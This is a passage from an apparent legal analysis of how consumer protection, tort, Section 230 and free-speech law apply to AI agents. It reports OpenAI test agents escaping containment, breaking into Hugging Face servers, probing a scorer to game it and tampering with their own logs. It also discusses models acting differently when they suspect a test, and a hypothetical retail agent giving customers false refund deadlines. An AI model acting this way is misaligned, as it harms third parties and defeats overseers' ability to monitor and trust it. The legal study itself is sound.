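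The deception count would be much weaker if OpenAI had never called ChatGPT safe, but the unfairness count might survive because it depends on harm the public could not reasonably avoid. Even in that count, Florida blames the company's decisions rather than treating each harmful answer as a separate unfair act. In a passage quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices*, the state attributes the harm to OpenAI's "misrepresentations about ChatGPT" and its "careless introduction" of the product.

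On September 28 Florida asked the court for a temporary injunction in the same case. Sutton (2026), in *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*, reports that the state now also relies on incidents in which OpenAI's systems broke into outside servers. Perry (2026), in *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*, adds that the attorney general, James Uthmeier, says OpenAI has admitted that it can't regulate its own technology. The incidents bring the case closer to the conduct of AI agents, but Florida cites them as reasons for an urgent order and would still have to prove that OpenAI violated the statute.

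A group of 42 state attorneys general is also investigating OpenAI. AzerNEWS's *OpenAI investigated by 42 US State attorneys general* reports that in June 2026 New York issued a subpoena on the group's behalf for records on OpenAI's marketing, how it keeps users engaged, its handling of personal and health data, and its safety policies for minors and older people. OpenAI said it would engage constructively. Six months earlier, 42 attorneys general had written to technology companies about harmful chatbot conversations, according to the *Wiley Consumer Protection Download* (2025). The letter only asked for safeguards such as warnings, whereas a subpoena can compel a company to hand over records.

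The next table shows how far these state matters attack a system's behaviour.

| State matter | Stage | Is the system's conduct part of the alleged violation? |
|---|---|---|
| Texas and Pieces Technologies | Settlement | No; the case concerns accuracy claims |
| Utah against Snap | Complaint | Partly; the state objects to the chatbot's advice and to Snap's release of it |
| Kentucky against Character Technologies | Complaint | Partly; the state objects to a service that allegedly exposed children to harm |
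| Florida against OpenAI | Complaint, with a request for an injunction | Partly; mainly in the unfairness and unconscionability counts |
| 42 states and OpenAI | Investigation | No allegation yet |

Massachusetts's settlement with the lender Earnest went further than any of these in treating an automated system's results as the violation, but Earnest's scoring models were not AI agents.

The private lawsuit *Garcia v. Character Technologies* is closer to the refund example. The mother of a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide sued partly under Florida's UDAP law. She alleged that some characters presented themselves as real people or licensed therapists, so the alleged false statements came from the chatbots themselves. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case continue, but the parties later settled. Mills counts five wrongful-death settlements involving companion chatbots. These settlements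 may make other companies more careful, but they did not resolve whether a chatbot's false statement is legally the company's.

### The change in federal priorities

Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC when it launched Operation AI Comply, said that there was "no AI exemption from the laws on the books". The commissioners voted 5–0 for each of the four cases about companies' claims. They split only on the Rytr case, which Ferguson and another Republican voted against.

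In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to remove obstacles to AI innovation, which led to the AI Action Plan and the reversal on Rytr. Skadden describes the result as a "dual approach" in which the FTC still pursues false claims about AI but has largely stopped bringing cases over what AI products can do. The FTC set aside its final order against Rytr on its own initiative, which Skadden says it appears to have done only once or twice before in about two decades.

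Mufarrige favors restraint, objects to bans on tools that someone might misuse, and argues that the Rytr complaint showed no likely injury and ignored the benefits of AI. In Mufarrige's view, false advertising is a better target because buyers are more willing to try a new technology if they can trust what sellers tell them. The FTC can use studies to learn about new risks before it decides whether to sue.

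The agency also has political reasons to be careful. In 1978 it proposed limits on advertising sugary food during children's television programmes, and Congress responded by curbing its powers. Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) uses this history to criticise the current leadership's draft policy on AI accuracy. The agency has not been consistently careful, however, because the draft covers how companies may steer their models' answers, which goes well beyond ordinary advertising.

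Nair raises the main objection to the dual approach, that honest advertising does not make an agent safe. The FTC's choice of cases also gives companies a reason to say as little as possible about what their agents do. Consumers cannot sue under Section 5 themselves. State attorneys general can use their own laws, and Tech Times' *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman as States Open New Front* (2026) describes them as leading on AI accountability. But a company may then face different demands in different states, which supporters of a light federal approach also want to avoid.

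The argument for restraint is persuasive for a supplier whose customers might misuse a general tool, but much weaker for the retailer, which used the agent on its own customers and kept their refunds. The Rytr decision doesn't prevent the FTC from suing over the false deadlines. Section 19 generally gives the FTC three years to seek refunds, so misconduct in December 2026 could still lead to a case in late 2029, under the next administration.

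### What a lawyer can predict

The record is most useful to a vendor planning its advertising. A vendor that promises a specific accuracy rate, guaranteed earnings or an agent that needs no supervision, without tests to support the promise, faces a real risk of an FTC case under leaders of either party. Selling only to businesses does not protect it, since by DLA Piper's count, seven of the last eight AI-washing cases involved claims to business customers. The likely result is a settlement that restricts the vendor's claims, with a payment that depends on whether it broke a rule and how much money it has left.

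The states are the greater concern for a company whose chatbot talks to children, though most of their cases are too recent to show how courts will rule.

This record helps the retailer much less. No American enforcer appears to have won a contested ruling that a business broke a consumer protection law because its AI agent told customers something false without being instructed to lie. It is also unclear how much testing a court would expect before launch, or whether each false message would count as a separate violation. At Florida's maximum of $10,000 each, 1,200 violations would expose the retailer to $12 million in penalties over refunds worth $48,000. Florida would have to show that the retailer knew or should have known that the messages were deceptive. A case about a wrong refund deadline would be one of the easier ways to settle these questions, because there would be transcripts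 and an order record for every customer, but an attorney general might not think $48,000 in refunds justified bringing it.

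## When an agent harms outsiders and no sale is involved

Consumer protection law offers much less to people who had no dealings with anyone behind the agent than to the customers in the refund example, who had bought something from the retailer. The clearest real case so far comes from an internal test in which the agents had no customers.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had asked them to. The two companies had a commercial relationship, but Hugging Face was the seller and OpenAI was the customer.

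In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes the test as a routine measurement of how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It runs such tests before releasing a model so that it can design suitable safeguards, and it had disabled some protections to measure the models' full capabilities. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which it also sells, and a research prototype that it never meant to release. The prototype did most of the damage.

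The table lists what OpenAI knew and when.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw agents using the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue |
| July 5 | Staff found that agents had taken control of an internal system, and shut it down |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumed tests of this kind |
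| July 11–13 | Agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced a break-in |
| July 19–20 | A new alert led OpenAI to its own agents |
| July 21 | OpenAI disclosed its role |

OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their models also hacked real systems during testing.

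The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face and OpenAI differ on whether the agents also saw users' data. Ian Reynolds, Hugging Face's AI policy manager, said on August 24 that the agents had read no datasets, models or other user records, according to MLex (2026). Two days later, OpenAI reported that one agent had read ten protected rows of a dataset and that another had copied a small part of a private dataset into a public one. If the ten rows belonged to one of Hugging Face's users, an enforcer could name a victim other than Hugging Face.

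The agents' aim is also in dispute. State officials said the agents were trying to steal an answer key. METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that studied the incident at OpenAI's request, found that the agents could already produce answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The agents also tampered with logs of their own actions. On either account they were not after money, so wire fraud would be a poor fit even if someone at OpenAI had known. Forlini notes that OpenAI did not publish the prompt it gave the agents, which would be the best evidence of what its staff had asked for.

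### The investigations

On August 3, fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, arguing that OpenAI had been on notice of the risk and may have violated state and federal law, including consumer protection and data privacy statutes (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They did not identify a particular statute or an injured consumer. They asked OpenAI to preserve its records, protect whistleblowers, and stop tests that prompt models "to pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths" until it could show it could run them responsibly.

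Alabama signed the letter and then opened its own investigation. Attorney General Steve Marshall said on August 24 that his office would examine whether OpenAI had violated the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, Alabama Attorney General, 2026). The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* points out that none of the state's sixteen requests for records mentions Alabama consumers, not even the one about losses. OpenAI could use this to contest the subpoena's scope, according to the article. OpenAI's answers were due on September 14, and neither side appears to have announced anything since.

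The FTC confirmed on September 30 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over dangers to consumers, according to Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). The investigation began in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. On October 14 the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic each a subpoena of more than 50 pages. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reports that the agency wants records on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. OpenAI promised to "engage constructively", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*.

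The latest known step came on October 26. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, reports that the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and had sent similar demands to people at other AI companies. The agency does not appear to have filed a complaint against anyone.

Other states have followed. California opened an investigation in September and then served a subpoena, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* describes the subpoena as part of a broader investigation into the cybersecurity risks of OpenAI's models. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on November 16, appears to be the first in which a state challenges the testing itself.

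Delaware has also served a subpoena, according to *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026). A year earlier, the state had approved OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit company after OpenAI made safety commitments to obtain approval. Delaware might be able to enforce those commitments without finding an injured consumer.

### What Alabama's statute covers

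Lawyers disagree about whether consumer protection law applies to an incident like this. Alan Raul, president of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, told MLex that it was a "stretch" to apply it to a noncommercial internal test that did not affect consumers directly. He thought a creative lawyer could make the argument, "but a wise judge would not accept it". Daniel Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown, is more hopeful. He argues that these statutes are most flexible when attorneys general use them, because they can allege a broad violation without tying it to a specific consumer. He also points to Alabama's list of forbidden practices, which ends with "any other unconscionable, false, misleading, or deceptive act or practice" in trade or commerce.

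Raul's objection depends partly on what counts as trade. The Alabama statute defines it to include advertising, selling and distributing goods or services, and "any trade or commerce affecting the people of this state". OpenAI's sales of ChatGPT in Alabama easily qualify. A test that nobody paid for, run on OpenAI's own servers, qualifies only if a court treats developing a product as part of selling it. That argument is reasonable for GPT-5.6 Sol, but less reasonable for a prototype that OpenAI never planned to sell.

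The statute's definition of a consumer supports Wilf-Townsend. A consumer is a natural person who buys goods or services for personal, family or household use, which excludes Hugging Face. A private plaintiff must also show monetary damage to a consumer. But the attorney general can ask a court to stop an unlawful practice without meeting either requirement.

To obtain a civil penalty of up to $2,000 per violation, Alabama must show that someone "knowingly" engaged in a forbidden practice. OpenAI did not know that its agents were inside Hugging Face until about a week after the intrusion ended, so it did not knowingly let them in. But it knew by July 5 that agents had taken over one of its internal systems. Knowledge becomes much easier to prove if the state defines the practice as describing a test environment as secure while knowing that it was not.

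Alabama's catch-all clause also omits "unfair", which appears in Section 5 and many other state laws. Alabama courts must give weight to federal interpretations of Section 5, so the state could try to argue that "unconscionable" covers unfair conduct. A claim based on false or misleading conduct would be safer.

### Safety claims that did not match practice

Vivian Dong of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a legal non-profit, suggests that a state could compare what OpenAI told the public about its safety practices, including in blog posts, with what it did. She accepts that false advertising claims usually concern material such as television and newspaper ads. But she argues that OpenAI emphasises safety so much that a state could treat its safety statements as part of its brand messaging to consumers.

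California has some precedent for this. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), a man sued Nike over letters and press releases in which it defended working conditions at its suppliers' overseas factories. Nike argued that it was joining a public debate. The state's highest court held that a company's factual statements about its own operations can be commercial speech if it makes them to promote sales, even outside an advertisement. A blog post about how OpenAI contains its models could fall under the same rule. The decision does not bind Alabama's courts, but it may help California in its own case.

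The statement would also have to be specific. "We take safety seriously" is too vague for a court to call false. A claim that the company tests dangerous capabilities only in isolated environments is factual, and if OpenAI made that claim to customers after the events of May and June, those events would be strong evidence against it.

OpenAI's best answer is that its testing of an unreleased model is not material to customers, because someone who pays for ChatGPT to help with homework receives the same product however careful that testing is. But buyers also care how products are made, and the FTC acts against false "Made in USA" labels even when the foreign product works just as well. A survey could show whether subscribers would have chosen another company's product if they had known about the earlier escapes.

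This theory fits the statutes best, and the FTC's request for marketing materials suggests that its lawyers are considering it. The penalties are hard to predict because they depend on how a court counts violations. In Alabama, the maximum is $2,000 if one misleading post counts as one violation, but it would be $200 million if a court counted each of, say, 100,000 subscribers in the state who saw the post. A victory would also leave the underlying problem in place, because OpenAI could comply by changing its statements without changing its tests.

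The deception theory is easier to apply to a product the public uses. In the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the state accuses OpenAI of suppressing internal safety warnings about ChatGPT while marketing it aggressively. According to Curi, the attorneys general who sued OpenAI on October 14 also accuse it of misleading its chatbot's users about safety.

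### Unfair exposure to risk

An enforcer could instead argue that OpenAI exposed the public to danger, regardless of what it had said about safety. Section 5 covers practices that are "likely to cause" substantial injury, so the FTC does not have to wait until consumers lose money. The people at risk need not be the defendant's customers. In *Neovi*, fraudsters drew on the bank accounts of people who were not Neovi's customers. That answers part of Raul's objection, though Neovi sold a service to the public and OpenAI's test had no customers.

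Proving likely injury is harder. LabMD, a medical laboratory, exposed a file with personal details of about 9,300 patients through file-sharing software on an office computer. The FTC found this unfair although it had identified no patient who suffered identity theft. The federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia put the FTC's order on hold in 2016, doubting that a low probability of harm could count as "likely". In 2018 it set the order aside for a different reason. The FTC had demanded a reasonable security programme without specifying what the company had to do.

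An order requiring OpenAI to "test safely" would have the same defect. The FTC could avoid it by listing specific measures, such as stopping any test in which an agent reaches the internet without permission.

The cost-benefit part of the unfairness test favours the enforcer more than one might expect. Testing models for dangerous abilities benefits the public, but the practice being judged is testing them without adequate containment or monitoring. OpenAI reports that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe. It had removed some protections to measure what the models could do, but a monitor that only alerts staff need not limit the models. Given the warnings from May, June and early July as well, OpenAI would have difficulty arguing that nobody could have foreseen the need for a precaution.

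The missing element is substantial injury to consumers. Hugging Face had to investigate and repair its systems. The FTC has sometimes treated small businesses as consumers, but Hugging Face is not small; a month after the break-in, it was exploring a sale that would value it at $13 billion, according to The Next Web. On the facts published so far, an unfairness case would probably fail for lack of consumer injury. It would be much stronger if agents shut down a hospital's booking system in a similar incident.

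### Public nuisance

Dong and Raul both told MLex that states might turn to public nuisance, an old doctrine against unreasonable interference with rights everyone shares, such as using a road or river. It does not require a sale, a false statement or, usually, intent to harm. A court can also order the defendant to stop, which is close to what the fifteen states asked of OpenAI.

Raul doubts this incident would be a good test, because it caused no "obviously significant" damage beyond the cost of investigation and repair. A public nuisance claim would also be difficult because Alabama's code defines a public nuisance as one that damages everyone who comes within its sphere of operation, but the agents entered particular companies' private systems. The state would have to show a danger to the wider public, perhaps by arguing that the agents might have gone on to attack other services.

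Courts have also become wary of stretching public nuisance law. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers, holding that the doctrine does not cover the marketing and sale of lawful products. OpenAI could cite that decision, but it would be of limited help because a test that spills over into other people's computers is more like a factory leaking chemicals than a company selling a drug.

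### Where the older statutes run out

The incident exposes some gaps in the older statutes, and other kinds of agent failure expose more.

When there is no trade and no consumer, negligence law could still apply, because it protects people whom a careless activity foreseeably endangers, whether or not they bought anything. But many states do not allow negligence claims for purely financial losses, so Hugging Face would have to persuade a court that altering its servers damaged its property. The company has shown no sign of wanting to sue, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's cooperation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

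People affected by an agent may be unable to sue in federal court if they can't show a concrete injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and criminals. The Supreme Court allowed damages only for the 1,853 whose reports had gone to a third party. It held that the others had suffered no concrete harm and so could not sue in federal court, even though Congress had given them a right to damages. People whose data an agent looked at but never used might be unable to sue for the same reason. State data breach laws can help, since they may require a company to notify people before anyone has lost money. Public enforcers can also sue without having been injured themselves.

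*No person had the required state of mind.* The federal hacking statute protects outsiders even when no sale is involved, but it requires intentional access. If a court treated the agents as OpenAI's tools, as the Ninth Circuit treated Perplexity's assistant, the access would be OpenAI's. Intent would still be missing, because no employee meant to enter Hugging Face's systems and a court cannot attribute the agents' apparent aims to OpenAI. Negligence claims avoid this problem, and so do claims under UDAP laws that don't require knowledge.

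*Several agents with different owners cause the harm together.* METR and Redwood Research identified about 1,200 agents that had exchanged messages, around 700 of which took part in the attack. All of them belonged to OpenAI. If they had belonged to forty companies, each company could have blamed the others, and each company's instructions might not have looked dangerous on their own. Tort law partly addresses this problem. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, who could not prove which of them had hit him. California's highest court required each hunter to prove that he had not caused the injury. The same rule works for agents if every owner was careless and the victim can bring all of them to court. If the agents fix prices, antitrust law may apply, but it generally requires an agreement, and agents can raise prices in parallel without one.

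*The agent runs on an open-weight model, and nobody can find its operator.* A person might download a model, run it on rented servers under a false name and stop paying attention to it. An enforcer could still act against the infrastructure, as Microsoft has done by suing unnamed defendants to take over internet domains that controlled networks of infected computers. This can stop an agent, but it doesn't compensate victims. A victim might sue the company that published the model for negligence or a defective product. The publisher would reply that it had no control over the model after release, and that courts disagree about whether software is a product.

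*Nobody detects the conduct.* OpenAI connected its agents with the Hugging Face break-in only after the victim had announced it. In the refund example, detection may be even less likely, because customers who believe a false deadline have no reason to complain. If the retailer had a 10% chance of getting caught and would then have to repay only the $48,000 it had kept, its expected cost would be $4,800, and it would profit on average.

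Reporting laws, the obvious remedy, have limited coverage. California, Illinois and New York have passed AI transparency laws. At the end of August only California's was in force, and Wilf-Townsend noted that it does not clearly require a company to report incidents that are neither deadly nor seriously damaging. The EU's duty to report serious incidents applies from August 2027, according to The Next Web. In October, a federal task force co-chaired by the FTC's chairman announced that all AI companies must report and fix incidents immediately, Curi reports. All of these rules depend on the company noticing the incident.

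### What the proposals would add

Wilf-Townsend thinks that it makes sense for states to use flexible older laws to investigate, but that it would be a mistake to conclude that more specific laws are unnecessary. The table compares four proposals against the gaps.

| Gap | AI AGENT Act | SAFE AI Act's liability rule | Strict liability for dangerous activities | Agents designed to obey the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
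| No trade or consumer | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the design works |
| No measurable injury | No | Probably not | Only with damages beyond the actual loss | Yes, by preventing the act |
| No human state of mind | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Several owners | Partly, by identifying agents | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Open-weight model, no reachable operator | No | Possibly, against the developer | Possibly, against the developer | Only until someone retrains the model |
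| Undetected conduct | Partly, through records | No | No | Yes, if the design works |

Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act would help most with evidence. According to The Regulatory Review, an agent would need documented authorisation from its user, limited in scope and easy to revoke, and companies would have to keep records of what the agent did. NIST, the federal standards institute, would identify technical standards for agents and websites to recognise each other. If agents from several companies harmed someone, the companies' records might show which agent did what.

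The main objection is that the bill covers consumer-facing agents. OpenAI's test agents did not deal with consumers and had escaped the limits on their scope, so the bill would probably not have applied to them. Someone running an open-weight model anonymously would be unlikely to comply with the bill.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress with one Republican backer, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Under the draft, Hugging Face would not have to show that it was a consumer or that anyone at OpenAI meant to harm it.

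This rule is easy to justify when one company trains, deploys and instructs the agent, as OpenAI did, but harder when someone other than the developer caused the harm. In the refund example, the retailer set the cost target, and the developer may never have heard of the retailer. The developer would either pay for a choice it did not make or argue that the action was not "unintended" because the retailer's instruction encouraged it. Congress could reduce this problem by letting developers recover the money from deployers who caused the harm. However, a developer that gives its model away would still have no contract with the deployer and no revenue from which to pay.

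Courts could reach a similar result without Congress. They already impose strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that training and deploying advanced AI should count as such an activity. He would also allow punitive damages when a small harm was nearly a disaster, based on the larger harm the company risked. His punitive damages proposal is one of the few that would help when the measurable injury is small.

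The existing test for a dangerous activity does not fit the Hugging Face incident well. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, the activity must create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. A break-in that copies data may cause no physical harm. OpenAI says it has since improved its monitoring and isolation, which suggests that reasonable care would have prevented this break-in and that ordinary negligence fits better. The punitive damages Weil proposes would also face constitutional limits. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would be valid. If Hugging Face had lost $2 million, punitive damages would rarely exceed $18 million, even if OpenAI had narrowly avoided a much greater disaster.

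Herbosch, who opposes a general overhaul of tort law, suggests a narrower form of strict liability. He would treat flawed training data like a faulty batch of brake pads, as a manufacturing defect for which the manufacturer is liable even if it was careful. Axios reports that OpenAI found a roughly similar flaw in its training, which had sometimes rewarded models for getting around the limits of their environment. That flaw came from the reward process rather than bad data, so a court would have to extend Herbosch's category to include it. The court would also have to accept that a model under test is a product, even though nobody had sold it.

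To prevent such harm, Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law and AI and several co-authors propose that developers design agents for high-stakes work to refuse illegal actions, even when breaking the law would serve the goals of the people they work for. The agents would have legal duties without becoming legal persons. O'Keefe and his co-authors expect future agents to identify the rules that apply, follow changes in the law and ask for help in difficult cases, because models can already reason about laws written in ordinary language. An agent like this would leave Hugging Face's systems alone even if nobody was watching, so the proposal addresses undetected conduct better than any liability rule.

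The proposal assumes, however, that developers can reliably make an agent do what they want, and misaligned behaviour is a failure to do so. OpenAI, for example, did not want its agents to leave the test environment. A developer could check an agent's obedience before release, but some models behave better when they identify a likely test. The proposal is also hard to apply to tests like OpenAI's. Attacking software inside the test environment was lawful and part of the agents' task, but attacking similar software outside it was neither. An agent would have to identify which side of the boundary it was on. If it mistook Hugging Face's servers for part of the exercise, it could break in while trying to obey the law.

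## Meeting the remaining defences and choosing a remedy

Even after an enforcer shows that the retailer's agent deceived 1,200 customers, the companies involved can raise defences that do not depend on whether the deadline was false. They may argue that a federal statute shields online services, that the Constitution protects an AI system's output, or that the customers agreed not to sue. If these defences fail, the available remedies depend largely on who brings the case.

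### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider", meaning anyone responsible, even partly, for creating or developing that information. A website can therefore host users' posts without being liable for each one. Section 230 does not apply to federal criminal cases, but companies can raise it as a defence against the FTC, the states and private plaintiffs.

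This defence does not help the retailer, whose own agent wrote the false deadlines. The vendor might have an argument if its software repeated word for word an outdated policy that the retailer supplied, but it would not have one for a deadline that isn't in any file.

The closest ruling so far is *Bouck v. Meta*. Investors lost money on Chinese penny stocks after seeing fraudulent advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, and alleged that Meta's AI tool had generated some of the false text and images. In March 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg held that Section 230 did not protect Meta from that claim. The same day, in *Suddeth v. Meta*, he applied Section 230 to a case in which scammers had written the advertisements and Meta's algorithms had only spread them. *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026) suggests one reading of *Bouck*, under which Section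 230 may cover text a model copies but not text it makes up.

Meta also argued that it had not known about the fraud because software reviewed the advertisements. Seeborg answered that Meta had chosen to use software. Goldman finds this superficial because it doesn't address when a machine "knows" something, but a retailer that uses one program to check another's messages should expect the same answer. The investors still lost, because Seeborg held in June that federal securities law barred their state-law claims if Meta had itself made false statements that led people to buy shares.

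Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) notes that a court let a platform keep its protection when it used AI to moderate posts, but warns that an AI summary of users' reviews may count as new content. A shopping agent that quotes a seller's false claim therefore has a stronger defence than one that adds a false claim of its own, such as "waterproof".

AI companies have sometimes avoided the defence. Character.AI did not raise it in a chatbot case that Fortune (2025) covered. Google did not raise it either when it tried to end a lawsuit by Robby Starbuck, an activist whom its AI tools had allegedly described as a sex offender. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, a Delaware judge, Adams (2026), let the case proceed in July. Google assumed for the purposes of its motion that AI output can be defamatory. In Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot*, one of Starbuck's lawyers expects companies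 to argue that a chatbot only remixes its training data, and says this should fail if the false information did not exist anywhere before the chatbot produced it. The lawyer has a client to serve, but the point is sound, and it would apply to an invented refund deadline.

A company that relies on Section 230 may now have to defend a whole lawsuit before that defence succeeds. On August 10, 2026, the Ninth Circuit held that the section is a defence to liability, not an immunity from suit, so a company that loses on Section 230 early in a case cannot appeal immediately. In a post in Techdirt's *section 230* series, Mike Masnick objects that early dismissal was the section's main benefit, because the cost of litigation alone can push a website to remove lawful posts. This concern is serious for a small forum but less so for a retailer answering questions about its own returns.

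Section 230 is an even weaker defence against claims about what an agent does. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a website required people to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, then used the answers to decide which listings each person saw. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not protect the questions or the filtering, but did protect a free-text box. In *HomeAway v. Santa Monica* (2019), the same court let a city stop rental websites from processing bookings for unlicensed homes, because taking a booking is not publishing. An agent that rejects a job applicant, withholds a payment or enters someone's server is also not publishing another person's information.

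### Protected speech

A company can hardly argue that the same sentence is both somebody else's information and its own speech. If it loses on Section 230, it may turn to the First Amendment. *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (Barthold, 2026) bases this defence on the public's right to receive information, whatever its source, and on developers' editorial control over training data, objectives and guardrails.

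Courts have not settled whether AI output is protected speech. In the *Garcia* case over a teenager's suicide, Judge Anne Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" (quoted by Courthouse News). The Free Speech Center points out that she limited this to the early stage of the case and allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's words. The parties settled before an appeals court could rule. Security Management reports that a Munich court went further in 2026, holding that statements in Google's AI search summaries have no free-speech protection because an algorithm produces them. Google said it would appeal, and an American court would apply a different constitution.

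In Minnesota, xAI is challenging a state ban on AI tools that generate fake nude images of people. A judge refused in September to suspend the law. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) quotes the court's view that xAI would have sued sooner if it had really feared irreparable harm. According to Gizmodo's *xAI Loses Legal Battle Against Minnesota Nudification Law*, the judge left the constitutional issues for a later ruling. Free speech is also at issue in a widow's suit against OpenAI, which alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the shooting that killed her husband at Florida State University (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

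*Meta v. Bonta* (August 2026) gives little reason to deny that an AI model's answers are speech. In that case, which is on appeal, a federal judge held that social media feeds are not the platforms' own expression because they mirror what users already like. An answer that a model composes is much less like a mirror than a feed of other people's videos is. The judge's reasoning therefore does not really support Crowell & Moring's view, in a follow-up alert, that features which generate new output may end up with neither Section 230 nor First Amendment protection.

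The refund case does not depend on any of this, because false commercial statements have no constitutional protection. *Comments of Free Press* (Jindia, Benavidez and Wood, 2026) condemns the FTC's draft policy on AI accuracy as censorship, but accepts that the agency should enforce the law against deceptive claims about how a product verifiably performs.

The free speech defence is also weak in hiring cases. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court said that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring does not become a regulation of speech because it may force an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign. A vendor could call its scores opinions, as Google once successfully did with its search rankings. But even if a score is an opinion, a rejected applicant is challenging the employer's use of it to turn her away.

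A break-in is even harder to describe as speech. On October 14, 2026, eight states sued OpenAI, mainly over its claims that its products were safe. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Iowa's suit also has a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents. OpenAI could try a First Amendment defence to the claims about harmful answers, but an agent that enters another company's servers is not expressing anything. With Florida's earlier suit, nine state courts now have many of the same claims before them, and they may rule differently.

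### Arbitration and class waivers

An arbitration clause sends disputes to a private decision-maker instead of a court, and a class waiver stops customers from bringing their claims together. Courts generally enforce both under the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a couple objected to paying $30.22 in tax on a phone advertised as free. The Supreme Court enforced the waiver even though few people would pursue such a small sum alone. The refund customers are in much the same position, with $40 each at stake.

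The retailer must first show that its customers agreed to the clause. In *Berman v. Freedom Financial* (2022), the Ninth Circuit required a conspicuous notice of the terms and some action that unambiguously shows acceptance. Customers who ticked "I agree" at checkout have probably accepted the clause. A shopper whose own AI agent ticked the box probably has too, although she may never have seen the clause.

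Someone who only asks a shop's agent for help has a better argument against being bound by the shop's terms. In a related dispute, Ashley St. Clair asked xAI's chatbot Grok to remove sexualised images of her. xAI allegedly treated her requests as acceptance of its terms, which would require her to sue in a court the company had chosen. *Asking Grok to delete fake nudes may force victims to sue* reports her lawyer's reply that she had little choice but to ask. In July 2026 a New York judge refused to delay moving what appears to be the same case to Texas, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (2026). If asking for help counts as accepting the terms, a retailer could bind customers by making them complain to its agent.

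The vendor and developer usually have no contract with the shoppers, and state contract law decides whether they can use the retailer's arbitration clause. Microsoft recently failed to force claims by ChatGPT users into arbitration (Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*).

Most arbitration clauses cover any dispute with the company, so it matters little whether the agent caused harm by its words or its actions. A stranger whose server an agent damages has normally accepted no terms. A clause doesn't stop public enforcers either. In *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), the Supreme Court let the agency seek money for an employee who had agreed to arbitrate, because the agency itself had not.

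Arbitration can also be expensive for the company, which usually pays most of the fees. Amazon dropped its arbitration clause in 2021 after lawyers filed about 75,000 individual claims over its Echo speakers. If all 1,200 refund customers filed, the fees could far exceed the refunds, but someone would first have to find and organise the customers.

### What the FTC can obtain

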